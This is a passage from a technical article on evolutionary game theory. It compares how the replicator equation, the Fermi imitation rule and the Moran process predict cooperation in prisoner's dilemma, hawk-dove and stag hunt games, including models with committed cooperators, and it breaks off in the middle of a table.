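Suppose w and β are positive. The linear factor is Δ times a positive constant. The Moran factor is Δ times w, divided by average fitness, which must be positive. The Fermi factor has the same sign as Δ because tanh has the same sign as its argument. In all three equations, cooperation therefore spreads when cooperators earn more than defectors, declines when they earn less, and stays constant when they earn the same.

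With two strategies, the sign of Δ determines the rest points, their stability and the final state reached from each starting point, so these are the same under all three equations. In the running stag hunt example, a population that starts with 51% cooperators ends up cooperating under any of them, at any selection intensity above zero.

Each equation can be written as the replicator equation multiplied by a positive speed factor that may vary with x. For the Fermi rule, this factor is tanh(βΔ/2)/Δ, which approaches β/2 as the payoff gap Δ approaches zero. The population therefore passes through the same states in the same order, but at a different speed. Traulsen and colleagues call the difference between the standard and adjusted equations a "dynamic rescaling of time". They also show that this difference can change the outcome when two separate populations interact, because a single rescaling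 of time cannot account for two different speed factors.

The agreement extends to any rule that makes agents more likely to copy the strategy with the higher payoff, and equally likely to copy either when payoffs are equal. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider a family of rules, including linear copying and the Fermi rule, in which the net rate of switching increases with the payoff difference and has the same sign. They also report that with more than two strategies, almost every nonlinear rule in the family allows a strategy to survive in some game even though a fixed mixture of other strategies always earns more.

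*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses the same reasoning in a model of political behaviour. It assumes that people copy in proportion to payoff differences, and acknowledges that the studies it draws on have not tested this. When only two behaviours are present, the one with the higher payoff spreads under any copying rule that favours higher payoffs. But the paper's long-run results for the full set of behaviours hold only for the replicator equation.

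Choosing a strategy directly, without copying anyone, can break the condition. Izquierdo and colleagues study a game in which two players earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Under the replicator equation, B spreads only if more than a third of the population already plays it. If agents instead choose between A and B with probabilities proportional to average payoffs, B eventually takes over from any positive starting share. For example, when 30% play B, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.6, so 46% of those who reconsider choose B. Since that exceeds the 30% already playing it, B spreads even though it earns less.

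The agreement also requires continuous time, meaning that agents reconsider a few at a time. If everyone reconsidered at once, the population could jump past a rest point. In the running hawk-dove game with the Fermi rule, each round would multiply a small deviation from the even mixture by 1 − β/8. For β above 16, this factor is below −1, so the population would swing from one side of the even mixture to the other in growing jumps. In continuous time, it settles at the even mixture for every β above zero.

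### How the speeds differ

The table gives the time each equation predicts for moving from the same starting point to the same endpoint. In one unit of time, each agent following the Fermi rule reconsiders its strategy once on average.

| Journey | Replicator equation | Fermi, β = 1 | Fermi, β = 10 | Fermi, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 90% to 10% cooperators | 8.8 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
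| Stag hunt, 60% to 90% | 7.5 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Stag hunt, 51% to 90% | 16.8 | 33.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

A hawk-dove population takes as long to go from 90% to 60% as a stag hunt population takes to go from 60% to 90%, and the other times match in the same way, because the two games' payoff gaps differ only in sign.

The replicator equation's time unit depends on the units of the payoffs, so the replicator column cannot show whether the equation is faster or slower than the Fermi rule in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two equations are identical at β ≈ 2.2, where tanh(β/4) = 1/2. In the stag hunt, no value of β makes them identical, because the payoff gap varies with x and tanh is not linear.

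When β is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, and the Fermi equation becomes

dx/dt ≈ (β/2) x(1 − x)Δ.

This is the weak-selection limit, which is the replicator equation with its speed multiplied by β/2. At β = 1 it predicts that the fall in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma takes 17.6 time units, close to the exact 17.9. At β = 10 it predicts 1.8 when the exact value is 4.5, so it no longer gives a usable estimate of speed.

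The Moran process also reduces to a multiple of the replicator equation when selection is weak, because average fitness is then nearly constant. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that the Moran process runs twice as fast as the Fermi rule at the same selection intensity. With almost no selection, the Moran process changes the population whenever an offspring replaces an agent with the other strategy, while under the Fermi rule an agent that compares itself with someone using the other strategy switches only about half the time.

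Not every copying rule has a weak-selection limit. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) gives the example of a copying function that is zero whenever the role model earns less and is not smooth where payoffs are equal. If a rule copies anyone who earns even slightly more, halving all payoff differences changes nothing.

The Fermi rule approaches this behaviour when β is very large. Then tanh(βΔ/2) is close to 1 or −1 except where the payoffs are almost equal, and the share of cooperators rises or falls at a rate of about x(1 − x). It cannot change faster, because agents can switch only as often as they meet somebody with the other strategy. The fall from 90% to 10% therefore takes at least ln 81 ≈ 4.4 time units, and raising β from 10 to 100 shortens it by only 0.06 time units.

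Near a mixed rest point, speed under the Fermi rule keeps growing with β because the payoff gap is small and tanh has not yet levelled off. The slope of dx/dt there is exactly β/2 times the slope under the replicator equation. In the hawk-dove game, small deviations from the even mixture halve every 2.8 time units under the replicator equation and every 0.55 under the Fermi rule at β = 10. The same effect speeds up a population's move away from the tipping point in a stag hunt. Starting from 51%, the population reaches 90% about four times as fast under the Fermi rule at β = 10 as under the replicator equation, compared with 3.4 times as fast from 60%.

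### Does the Fermi rule give the replicator equation?

Fontanari states that a nonlinear copying rule such as the Fermi rule does not lead to the replicator equation in an infinite population. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) likewise reports that, of the update rules it compares, only the Fermi process fails to reproduce the replicator equation. Yet Traulsen and Hauert write that the replicator equation is recovered as the population grows without limit, and they illustrate this with simulations of the Fermi rule.

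These statements differ in whether they assume weak selection as well as a large population. As the population grows, the noise disappears, leaving the tanh equation. At any fixed β above zero, this differs from the replicator equation except in special cases, such as a constant payoff gap. If selection is also weak, the tanh equation reduces to the replicator equation times β/2. Traulsen and colleagues (2006) recover the replicator equation in this way, as the first-order term for small β.

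Fontanari is therefore right about the equation. But how much cooperation survives depends on the phase portrait, which is the same at every β above zero when there are two strategies and agents compare average payoffs. Fontanari's proof concerns agents who compare payoffs from single games. In that case, the Fermi rule's nonlinearity can change the phase portrait too, because random differences in payoff no longer average out.

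## What makes the two disagree even when nobody is committed?

With two strategies and no committed agents, the Fermi rule and the replicator equation both move the population toward the strategy with the higher payoff, so they predict the same outcome. This assumes that agents compare average payoffs, reconsider their strategies a few at a time, change strategy only by copying, and choose at random whom to consider copying. If one of these assumptions fails, or if there are more than two strategies, the predictions can differ.

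### Payoffs from a single game

Fontanari showed that copying in proportion to payoffs still gives the replicator equation when each agent knows only what it earned in one game. The Fermi rule does not give that equation in this case, and the difference can move a tipping point.

The effect isn't visible in the running stag hunt because that game is symmetric. A stag hunt with R = 1, P = 0, T = 0.5 and S = −0.2 is asymmetric. Its payoff gap is 0.7x − 0.2, so the replicator equation has its tipping point at x ≈ 0.286. Suppose a cooperator and a defector have each played one game, against different partners, and compare their payoffs.

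| Cooperator earned | Defector earned | Probability | Cooperator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | x² | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | x(1 − x) | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | x(1 − x) | −0.7 |
| −0.2 | 0 | (1 − x)² | −0.2 |

Proportional copying responds to the average lead, which is the payoff gap. The Fermi rule responds to the average of tanh(β × lead / 2). When β is very large, this is 1 for every positive lead and −1 for every negative one, so a lead of 0.2 counts as much as a lead of 1. The cooperator is ahead whenever its partner cooperated, which has probability x, and behind otherwise. The average is therefore 2x − 1, which is zero at the tipping point, x = 0.5.

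A population with 40% cooperators would end up cooperating under the replicator equation, because cooperators earn more on average, and defecting under the Fermi rule, because they lose 60% of the comparisons.

The effect is smaller when both agents play the same partner. Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, show that for proportional copying such a scheme gives the same result as comparing average payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, the tipping point still moves.

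| β | Average payoffs | One game each, same partner | One game each, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.289 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.436 | 0.467 |
| 100 | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The shift can be much larger. In Sigmund's coordination game, a player who tries the better strategy alone loses 100. The Fermi rule with payoffs from single games and β = 10 lowers the tipping point in this game from 98% to 50%, because losing by 100 has almost the same effect on copying as losing by 1. In his snowdrift game, the equilibrium share of cooperators rises from 40% to 50%.

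In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcome is the same at every β. A cooperator earns more than the defector it is compared with only if the cooperator met a cooperator and the defector met another defector, which happens in at most a quarter of comparisons.

### Competitors who play each other

Agents may also average their payoffs over a few games. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Hauert and Miȩkisz (2018) give each agent k random partners and find that k makes no difference under proportional copying. A small k makes the payoffs of agents with the same strategy vary more, but doesn't change their average. This variation matters under the Fermi rule, whose prediction approaches the one for average payoffs only as k grows.

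Their main result concerns an agent and its model who also play each other, as neighbours on a grid do. If one of the k games is always against the competitor, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's payoff becomes

[(k − 1)Δ + S − T] / k.

In all three running examples T is larger than S, so the extra term favours defectors. With k = 4, the share of cooperators in the hawk-dove mixture falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and the tipping point of the stag hunt rises from 1/2 to 5/6. With k = 3, defection takes over in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over even without the extra term, but the term makes it happen faster.

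Hauert and Miȩkisz simulated the snowdrift game with 10,000 agents and four partners each, and the results matched their formula. Cooperators disappeared once the ratio c/(2b − c) reached 3/5, where c is the cost of clearing the drift and b is the benefit of getting home. Sigmund's game, with a cost of 30 and a benefit of 40, is exactly at this threshold, where the replicator equation predicts 40% cooperators.

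This shift also appears under proportional copying, so the Fermi rule's curve does not cause it. It also affects what researchers conclude about grids. Comparing a grid with the ordinary replicator equation can suggest that spatial structure harms cooperation in the snowdrift game. When Hauert and Miȩkisz instead compared it with the version of the equation in which competitors play each other, spatial structure always helped cooperation.

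### Everyone reconsidering at once

If all agents reconsider in the same round, they respond to a payoff gap that their own switching is about to change, which is why the Fermi rule loses the stable hawk-dove mixture once β exceeds 16. In the running game, the new share of cooperators after each round is

x + x(1 − x) tanh(β(1/2 − x)/2).

At β = 20, the population eventually alternates between about 42% and 58% cooperators. As β grows without limit, the rule becomes x² when x is above one half and 1 − (1 − x)² when it is below. Starting from 60%, the share then goes through 36%, 59%, 35%, 58%, 33%, 55%, 31%, 52%, 27%, 46%, 71% and 51%, and never settles. Two populations that start close together drift apart, because each round multiplies small differences by a factor of up to 1.5.

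The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt do not have this problem because their populations move away from any mixed rest point, so they cannot jump back and forth across it. In hawk-dove, the instability also depends on how many agents reconsider together. If only a tenth reconsider in each round, the mixture stays stable until β reaches 160.

The replicator equation in steps of one time unit gives x + x(1 − x)(1/2 − x), which multiplies small deviations by 3/4 each round, so the mixture stays stable. Longer steps can destabilise it too. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, study three models that all become the replicator equation as the time step shrinks to zero:

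- **Reproduction:** each strategy's users multiply according to their payoff. The population converges to the mixture for any step size.
- **Imitation:** agents copy better-earning agents in proportion to the payoff difference. In the running hawk-dove game, the mixture becomes unstable at a step of 8. The model breaks down above 16, where shares could leave the range from 0 to 1, and just below that limit it is chaotic.
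- **Exponential weights:** agents choose strategies with weights that grow exponentially with accumulated payoff. The mixture also becomes unstable at 8, after which the population alternates between two values.

Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points, and the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Exponential weights also become chaotic at large enough steps unless the mixture is exactly even. For a game whose mixture is 45%, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found cycles of three steps starting at a step size of about 12.5 under imitation and about 55.5 under exponential weights.

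One comparison per agent cannot produce a step of 8. The probability of copying is the step times the payoff gap, and the largest gap in the running game is 1/2, so a step above 2 would push the probability above 1. At a step of 2, small deviations from the mixture still halve every round. The Fermi rule avoids this limit because its curve is steep near equal payoffs and flat elsewhere. Close to the mixture, it acts like imitation with a step of β/2, while its probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

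### Three or more strategies

With n strategies, the mean dynamic of the Fermi rule is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ tanh(β(πᵢ − πⱼ)/2).

Replacing tanh(β(πᵢ − πⱼ)/2) with πᵢ − πⱼ gives the replicator equation. The two equations have the same rest points. If all strategies in use earn the same, every term is zero in both equations. Otherwise, the one that earns most has at least one positive term and no negative ones, so its share grows.

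Near a rest point where all strategies are present, payoff differences are small and tanh is nearly linear, so the Fermi equation is approximately the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. A small disturbance therefore grows under both equations or shrinks under both, but at different speeds. A rare new strategy introduced at a rest point also spreads under both or neither. Far from rest points, tanh shrinks large payoff differences proportionally more than small ones, so the population follows different paths under the two equations.

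This can make a difference in rock-paper-scissors games, which Claussen and Traulsen (2008) use in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* to describe male lizards with three mating strategies. Orange-throated males hold large territories, yellow-striped males sneak into them, and blue-throated males guard territories small enough to keep sneakers out. Once sneakers are rare, holding a large territory is an advantage again.

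In their rock-paper-scissors model, the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −s for a loss. Under the replicator equation, the population spirals in to the even mixture if s is below 1 and out towards the edges, where one strategy is nearly absent, if s is above 1. At s = 1, it circles the mixture in closed loops. The Fermi rule gives the same three cases, but the loops at s = 1 need a separate argument because a linear approximation cannot distinguish a closed loop from a very slow spiral. When s = 1, exchanging rock and paper reverses the sign of every payoff, so the mirror image of any path, run backwards, is also a path. The paths therefore close into loops, although their shape differs from that of the replicator equation's loops.

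Closed loops can disappear when the updating rule changes. Traulsen and colleagues studied Dawkins' Battle of the Sexes, in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Coy females do better against philanderers, faithful males do better against coy females, fast females do better among faithful males, and philanderers do better once females are fast. Males copy males and females copy females. Under proportional copying, the mix of strategies cycles in closed loops. Under the Moran process, a large population spirals in to the even mixture, because males and females differ in average fitness and so change at different speeds. Under the Fermi rule the loops close, because the payoff difference between a sex's two strategies depends only on the composition of the other sex.

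The Fermi rule can also create an outcome that the replicator equation lacks. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a loss gives a payoff of −1 and a win gives 0.6, except that rock gets 4 for beating scissors. The only rest point with all three strategies has 30% rock, 55% paper and 15% scissors, and it is stable under both equations. When almost everybody plays one strategy, the strategy that beats it grows and the strategy that loses to it shrinks. This gives three growth rates and three shrinking rates, one of each for each common strategy. The edges of the strategy space also attract the population if the product of the shrinking rates is larger than the product of the growth rates.

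| | Product of growth rates | Product of shrinking rates | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.44 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | repel |
| Fermi rule, β = 2 | 0.29 | 0.44 | attract |

Under the replicator equation, every population with all three strategies ends up at the mixture. Under the Fermi rule with β = 2, only populations that start close enough to it do. Those that start near the edges move from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors and back, and each phase lasts longer than the one before. The large payoff for rock stabilises the mixture under the replicator equation, but it has little effect under the Fermi rule because tanh(4) is barely larger than tanh(2). The edges begin to attract populations when β reaches about 0.7.

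### Random exploration

Agents may sometimes try a strategy without copying anyone. Suppose that an agent who reconsiders picks one of two strategies at random with probability μ, and otherwise follows the Fermi rule. Then

dx/dt = (1 − μ) x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2) + μ(1/2 − x).

Exploration pulls the population towards an even split of cooperators and defectors, while copying pulls it towards the strategy with the higher payoff. Changing β therefore affects where the population settles as well as how fast it moves, because it changes the strength of copying relative to exploration. In the running prisoner's dilemma with μ = 0.01, the share of cooperators settles at 16% for β = 0.1, 2% for β = 1 and 0.5% for β = 10.

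Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, found the same effect in the Moran process with mutation. In a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 individuals, cooperators settled at around 14% when the selection intensity w was 0.2, and at around 47% when it was 0.01. Mutation almost alone determined the mixture when selection was that weak.

In the running stag hunt, exploration can remove the tipping point. The tipping point exists only if β is above 8μ/(1 − μ), which is about 0.9 when one in ten decisions is random (μ = 0.1). At β = 0.5, every population ends up with half its members cooperating, whereas at β = 10 a population ends up with about 5% or 95% cooperators, depending on where it started. Without exploration, both values of β give the same tipping point and the same two outcomes.

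*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* compares four rules with mutation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma: the Moran process, a linear version of it, proportional copying and the Fermi rule. Players always cooperate, always defect or play Tit for Tat, which slightly lowers their payoff for remembering the other player's last move.

All four show the same sequence of changes as the mutation rate rises. At very low rates, a state of almost pure defection is stable and a mixture of strategies is unstable. Above a first threshold, the mixture becomes stable too. Above a second, the state near pure defection disappears and only the mixture remains. For the standard replicator equation with mutation and a Tit for Tat cost of 0.8, the thresholds are about 0.0016 and 0.005.

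For any given cost, the Fermi rule needs the highest mutation rate to stabilise the mixture, followed by proportional copying, the linear Moran process and the Moran process. In finite populations, the Fermi rule also tends to produce larger and faster oscillations around the mixture.

Part of this difference comes from selection intensity rather than from the shape of the Fermi curve. The comparison uses β = 1 with payoffs summed over ten rounds, so payoff differences can reach about 21 points. Proportional copying divides every difference by that maximum. Near the mixture, the Fermi rule therefore responds about ten times as strongly to payoff differences, so counteracting it takes more mutation.

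Even when an offspring's strategy is completely random, the rules give slightly different results. The Moran process then produces equal shares of all three strategies. Under proportional copying and the Fermi rule, agents with low payoffs are still more likely to be replaced, so the shares stay slightly unequal.

### Choosing whom to copy

So far, every agent has chosen whom to copy at random from the whole population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, separate this choice from the decision whether to adopt the other agent's strategy. If the choice is random and the decision favours higher payoffs, any strategy that always earns less than some other strategy dies out. This result covers the replicator equation and the Fermi rule. If the choice favours rare or common strategies, a strategy that always earns less can survive.

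One example is an agent that wants to learn about a different strategy. If it meets somebody with its own strategy, it tries again, up to m times in all. This helps rare strategies because users of common strategies often need several attempts, which gives them more chances to meet somebody with a rare one, while users of rare strategies find somebody different at once.

Applied to the running prisoner's dilemma with m = 2, this changes the Fermi rule's mean dynamic to

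dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(2 − x)p₊ − (1 + x)p₋].

At β = 1, a defector who has found a cooperator is 0.61 times as likely to switch as a cooperator who has found a defector. When cooperators are rare, however, defectors with two attempts are nearly twice as likely to find one as defectors with a single attempt, which more than offsets their lower chance of switching. The population settles at 13% cooperators with m = 2 and 28% with m = 3. In general, cooperators survive if m is larger than exp(β/2), which at β = 10 requires at least 149 attempts.

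Cooperators survive here only because the Fermi rule lets agents copy someone who earns less. If agents compare average payoffs and copy only those who earn more, no defector copies a cooperator, and cooperation dies out for every m. With randomly chosen role models, this rule and the noisier proportional rule of Traulsen and colleagues both gave the replicator equation. With repeated attempts, the noisier rule can also sustain some cooperation.

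Agents who follow the majority have the opposite effect and favour common strategies. Suppose each agent looks at three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and then decides by the Fermi rule. In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperation then has a tipping point, at 72% cooperators for β = 1 and 99.8% for β = 10. Above that share, everyone ends up cooperating, because agents rarely encounter a majority of defectors to copy.

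Mertikopoulos and Viossat also prove that dominated strategies can survive when agents copy only those who earn more, although this takes more than two strategies and a population that keeps cycling. In one simulation, they added to rock-paper-scissors a copy of scissors that always earns slightly less than scissors, and agents made up to four attempts to meet somebody with a different strategy. The copy kept losing users to scissors, but it also gained users from the other strategies whenever rock became rare enough for scissors to do well, and its own rarity gave it enough of an advantage to survive.

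## What does the replicator equation predict when some agents always cooperate?

Committed cooperators can affect ordinary agents in two ways. Ordinary agents play against them, which changes what cooperating and defecting earn, and ordinary agents may also copy them. "Replicator dynamics with committed agents" can therefore mean two different models:

- In Model A, ordinary agents play against committed agents but copy only one another.
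- In Model B, they copy committed agents as well.

Using Model B, Cardillo and Masuda found that enough committed cooperators bring about full cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Under Model A, all ordinary cooperators in that game still die out.

In both models, z is the number of committed cooperators per ordinary agent. At z = 0.25, there is one for every four ordinary agents, so committed cooperators make up 20% of the population.

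### Model A: ordinary agents never copy committed ones

Ordinary agents copy only one another, so a defector and a cooperator still compare strategies at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). Only the payoff gap changes. Out of every 1 + z agents, x + z cooperate and 1 − x defect, so the total share of cooperators is X = (x + z)/(1 + z). Putting X in place of x in the payoff gap, with R = 1 and P = 0, gives

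dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ, with Δ = [(x + z)(1 − T) + (1 − x)S] / (1 + z).

If the gap is zero at a cooperator share of x* without committed agents, then with them it is zero when the total share of cooperators, including committed agents, equals x*. The share of cooperators among ordinary agents is then x = x* − z(1 − x*).

| Game | No committed agents | z = 1/2 | z = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | ● ← ← ← ○ | ● ← ← ← ○ | ● ← ← ← ○ |
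| Hawk-dove | ○ → ● ← ○, mixture at 1/2 | ○ → ● ← ← ○, mixture at 1/4 | ● ← ← ← ○ |
| Stag hunt | ● ← ○ → ●, tipping point at 1/2 | ● ← ○ → → ●, tipping point at 1/4 | ○ → → → ● |

In the running prisoner's dilemma, committed cooperators benefit cooperators and defectors equally, so the gap stays at −1/2 for every z and ordinary cooperation dies out along the same curve as before. With one committed cooperator for every four ordinary agents, the ordinary agents all end up defecting and earn 0.3 each, while the committed agents lose 0.2 each. In another prisoner's dilemma, with T = 2 and S = −1/2, the gap is −(1 + X)/2, so committed cooperators make ordinary cooperation disappear faster.

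In hawk-dove, the stable fraction of ordinary agents who cooperate falls to x = 1/2 − z/2. With 1,000 ordinary agents and 200 committed cooperators, 400 of the ordinary agents cooperate in the long run. That makes 600 cooperators out of 1,200, the same number as if all 1,200 were ordinary. Total cooperation rises above one half only when z exceeds 1, because by then no ordinary agents are left to stop cooperating.

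In the stag hunt, the tipping point falls to 1/2 − z/2 and reaches zero at z = 1, when committed agents are half the population. In general, committed agents can guarantee cooperation only if their share of the whole population is at least as large as the original tipping point. In Sigmund's coordination game, where a player who tries the better strategy alone loses 100, guaranteeing cooperation takes more than 50 committed agents for every ordinary one.

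### "Willed" cooperators

A recent model reaches the same outcomes without any copying. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, call an agent "willed" if it keeps pursuing a goal regardless of changing costs and benefits. In their infinite population, a fixed share n₁ always cooperates and a fixed share n₂ always defects. The rest, m = 1 − n₁ − n₂, move towards whichever option has the higher payoff. The total share of cooperators therefore stays between n₁ and 1 − n₂.

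In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation falls to n₁. In the snowdrift game, it settles at the usual mixture if that lies between the two limits, an outcome that Huang and colleagues call "neutral substitution". In the stag hunt, everyone except the willed defectors ends up cooperating if n₁ exceeds the tipping point. But if willed defectors keep total cooperation below the tipping point, all the uncommitted agents defect too.

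Their equation has no factor x(1 − x), because an agent can start cooperating without copying anyone. So in hawk-dove, when no ordinary agent cooperates at the start, the ordinary agents keep defecting under Model A but move to the mixture in the willed model.

They also add random noise, which can push a stag hunt past its tipping point even when n₁ is too small to remove that point. The expected time until this happens falls exponentially as n₁ grows. For the running stag hunt example with a noise level of 0.2, their formula makes the wait about nine times shorter when a tenth of the population always cooperates. The formula omits the factor m, although their equation of motion contains it. With m included and their movement rate set to 1, the wait is about fourteen times shorter instead of nine.

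Huang and colleagues also simulated stag hunts on a 20-by-20 grid, with agents who plan their moves instead of copying others. When two hunters were enough to catch a stag, adding willed agents lowered the group's payoff. When the hunt took five or six, each additional willed agent raised it. When it took seven or more, a few willed agents made no difference, but a larger group helped.

### Facilitators who help only cooperators

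Committed cooperators could change the prisoner's dilemma if they stopped helping defectors. Mobilia (2012), in *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, studies such agents, called facilitators, whom ordinary agents never copy. A cooperator earns the same from meeting a facilitator as from meeting another cooperator, and a defector earns nothing from meeting a facilitator.

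Suppose that cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, and that facilitators make up a share F of the whole population. Without facilitators the payoff gap would be −c, as before. Only cooperators receive b from facilitators, which is worth bF on average, so the gap becomes

Δ = bF − c.

Cooperation takes over if F exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, and defection takes over if F is smaller. The payoff gap between cooperators and defectors doesn't depend on x, so selection changes direction at every x when F crosses c/b. Mobilia finds the same result for the Fermi rule and the Moran process, since selection under both favors the strategy with the higher payoff when nobody copies the facilitators.

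The example prisoner's dilemma has c = 1/2 and b = 3/2, so facilitators must make up more than a third of the population, which means z > 1/2. The same rule gives the same threshold in the other two example games. In hawk-dove, the mixture rises to 1/2 + z, whereas Model A lowers it. In the stag hunt, the tipping point falls to 1/2 − z.

*Evolutionary games with facilitators* (Mobilia, 2013) considers prisoner's dilemmas in which the gap does vary with x. In one example, ordinary cooperators die out if facilitators are less than 50% of the population, coexist with defectors between 50% and 80%, and take over above 80%. In another, there is a tipping point when facilitators make up between 20% and 50% of the population.

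### Model B: ordinary agents also copy committed ones

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, lets committed cooperators serve as parents in the Moran process, so ordinary agents can adopt their strategy. The committed cooperators never change strategy.

The fitnesses f_C and f_D have the same formulas as before, but the average payoffs in them now include games against committed agents. For each ordinary agent there are x + z cooperators and 1 − x defectors, with a combined fitness of

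F_total = (x + z)f_C + (1 − x)f_D.

The parent is a cooperator with probability (x + z)f_C / F_total, and the agent it replaces is a defector with probability 1 − x. The share of cooperators therefore rises at the rate (1 − x)(x + z)f_C / F_total. It falls when a defector replaces an ordinary cooperator, which happens at the rate x(1 − x)f_D / F_total. Subtracting, and using f_C − f_D = wΔ, gives

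dx/dt = (1 − x)[wxΔ + z f_C] / F_total.

At z = 0 this is the adjusted replicator equation. The term wxΔ describes ordinary agents responding to the payoff gap. The new term, z f_C, comes from ordinary agents copying committed cooperators, and it is positive whenever z > 0 because fitness is positive. Even if every ordinary agent defects, some soon copy a committed cooperator, so x = 0 is no longer a rest point.

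### When everyone cooperates

Full cooperation, x = 1, is still a rest point. It is stable if the square bracket is positive there. At x = 1 a cooperator's fitness is 1 and the payoff gap is 1 − T, so the bracket equals z − w(T − 1). Full cooperation is therefore stable if

z > w(T − 1).

Solving for T gives Masuda's condition, T ≤ 1 + z/w, which also includes the case of equality. S and P do not appear in the condition because there are no defectors left to meet.

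In Masuda's prisoner's dilemma, where R = 1, S = P = 0 and T > 1, the bracket is a downward-curving parabola in x that is positive at x = 0. If it is also positive at x = 1, it is positive everywhere in between, so the population ends up cooperating fully wherever it starts.

If T > 1 + z/w, the parabola crosses zero once, at a stable mixture. Multiplying the bracket by 1 + z and setting it to zero gives

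w(T − 1)x² + wz(T − 2)x − z(1 + z − w) = 0,

and the positive solution is

x* = [−wz(T − 2) + √(w²z²(T − 2)² + 4w(T − 1)z(1 + z − w))] / [2w(T − 1)].

At w = 1 this simplifies to x* = z/(T − 1). With T = 3/2 and three committed cooperators for every hundred ordinary agents, 6% of ordinary agents cooperate at w = 1 and 76% at w = 0.1. At w = 0.1, five committed cooperators per hundred ordinary agents are enough for everyone to cooperate.

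### Why selection intensity now affects the outcome

In Model A, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number changes only how fast the population evolves, as in the ordinary replicator equation. In Model B, weaker selection also produces more cooperation. When payoffs hardly matter, ordinary agents copy cooperators and defectors almost indiscriminately, but committed cooperators never switch to defection, so cooperation keeps gaining.

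Masuda's case for committed cooperators therefore depends on payoffs having a fairly small effect on copying. He points out that selection at w = 0.1 is not extremely weak. With T = 2, the highest possible fitness is then 11/9 times the lowest.

Adding the same constant to every payoff also changes the outcome, because it makes payoff differences smaller relative to total fitness. Adding ε to every payoff and using the sums directly as fitness is equivalent to choosing w = 1/(1 + ε).

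Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, prove that for every game and any positive z, all ordinary agents end up cooperating if selection is weak enough. They also relate the condition for full cooperation, which is T < 1 + z at w = 1, to Mobilia's facilitators. The same condition would hold if committed agents gave payoffs only to cooperators, although in Model B they cooperate with everyone.

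### Imperfect zealots and the snowdrift game

Masuda also considers agents who are only partly committed to cooperating. When one of them updates its strategy, it cooperates with probability p and otherwise follows the same rule as an ordinary agent. He solved the equations numerically from 361 starting points for each setting and found that the starting point made no difference.

At w = 0.1, almost everybody cooperated unless p and z were both small, even with T = 2.5. At w = 1 and T = 1.5, about 40% of ordinary agents cooperated over a wide range of settings. Lowering p from 1 to 0.9 made little difference, but the number of committed agents mattered a lot.

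The algebra explains why. Near full cooperation, Masuda's two equations give the stability condition

pz / (1 + (1 − p)z) > w(T − 1).

For small z, the left side is close to pz, so an agent who is 90% committed counts about nine tenths as much as a fully committed one. With z = 0.1, the left side is 0.089 when p = 0.9, compared with 0.1 when p = 1.

The snowdrift game in Masuda's paper has the same payoffs as the running hawk-dove game. He found far more than 50% cooperation among ordinary agents over a wide range of settings, especially at w = 0.1. With fully committed agents, everyone cooperates once z reaches w/2, which is 0.05 at w = 0.1 and 0.5 at w = 1. At w = 1, the stable share of cooperators among ordinary agents is 1/2 + z, so committed cooperators still increase ordinary cooperation, whereas under Model A they reduce it in the same game.

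### The three running games at w = 0.49

Cardillo and Masuda apply Model B to the three running games at selection intensities up to w = 0.49. They keep w below 1/2 so that fitness stays positive even when S = −1, the lowest payoff on their map. Multiplying the square bracket by 1 + z, which doesn't change its sign, gives the following expressions.

| Game | Bracket multiplied by 1 + z |
|---|---|
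| Prisoner's dilemma | z(1 + z − 3w/2) − (w/2)(1 − 2z)x |
| Hawk-dove | z(1 + z − w/2) + (w/2)x − wx² |
| Stag hunt | z(1 + z − 3w/2) − (w/2)(1 − 4z)x + wx² |

In the prisoner's dilemma, this expression is a straight line in x. At w = 0.49 it starts above zero, and for small z it crosses zero once, at a stable mixture. As z grows, the crossing rises to x = 1, which it reaches at z = w/2 = 0.245. In hawk-dove, the expression is a downward-curving parabola, and its crossing reaches x = 1 at the same z. In both games, ordinary cooperation rises smoothly to 100% as z approaches this threshold, and above it every population ends up cooperating fully.

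In the stag hunt the parabola curves upwards. For small z it crosses zero twice, first at a stable state with little cooperation and then at a tipping point. The two move towards each other as z grows and meet when

z(1 + z) = w / (16(1 − w)).

At w = 0.49 this gives z ≈ 0.057. Just below that value, a population that starts with universal defection settles at about 19% ordinary cooperators, but it reaches full cooperation just above that value.

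| z | Prisoner's dilemma | Hawk-dove | Stag hunt, starting from defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 56% | 3% (tipping point at 43%) |
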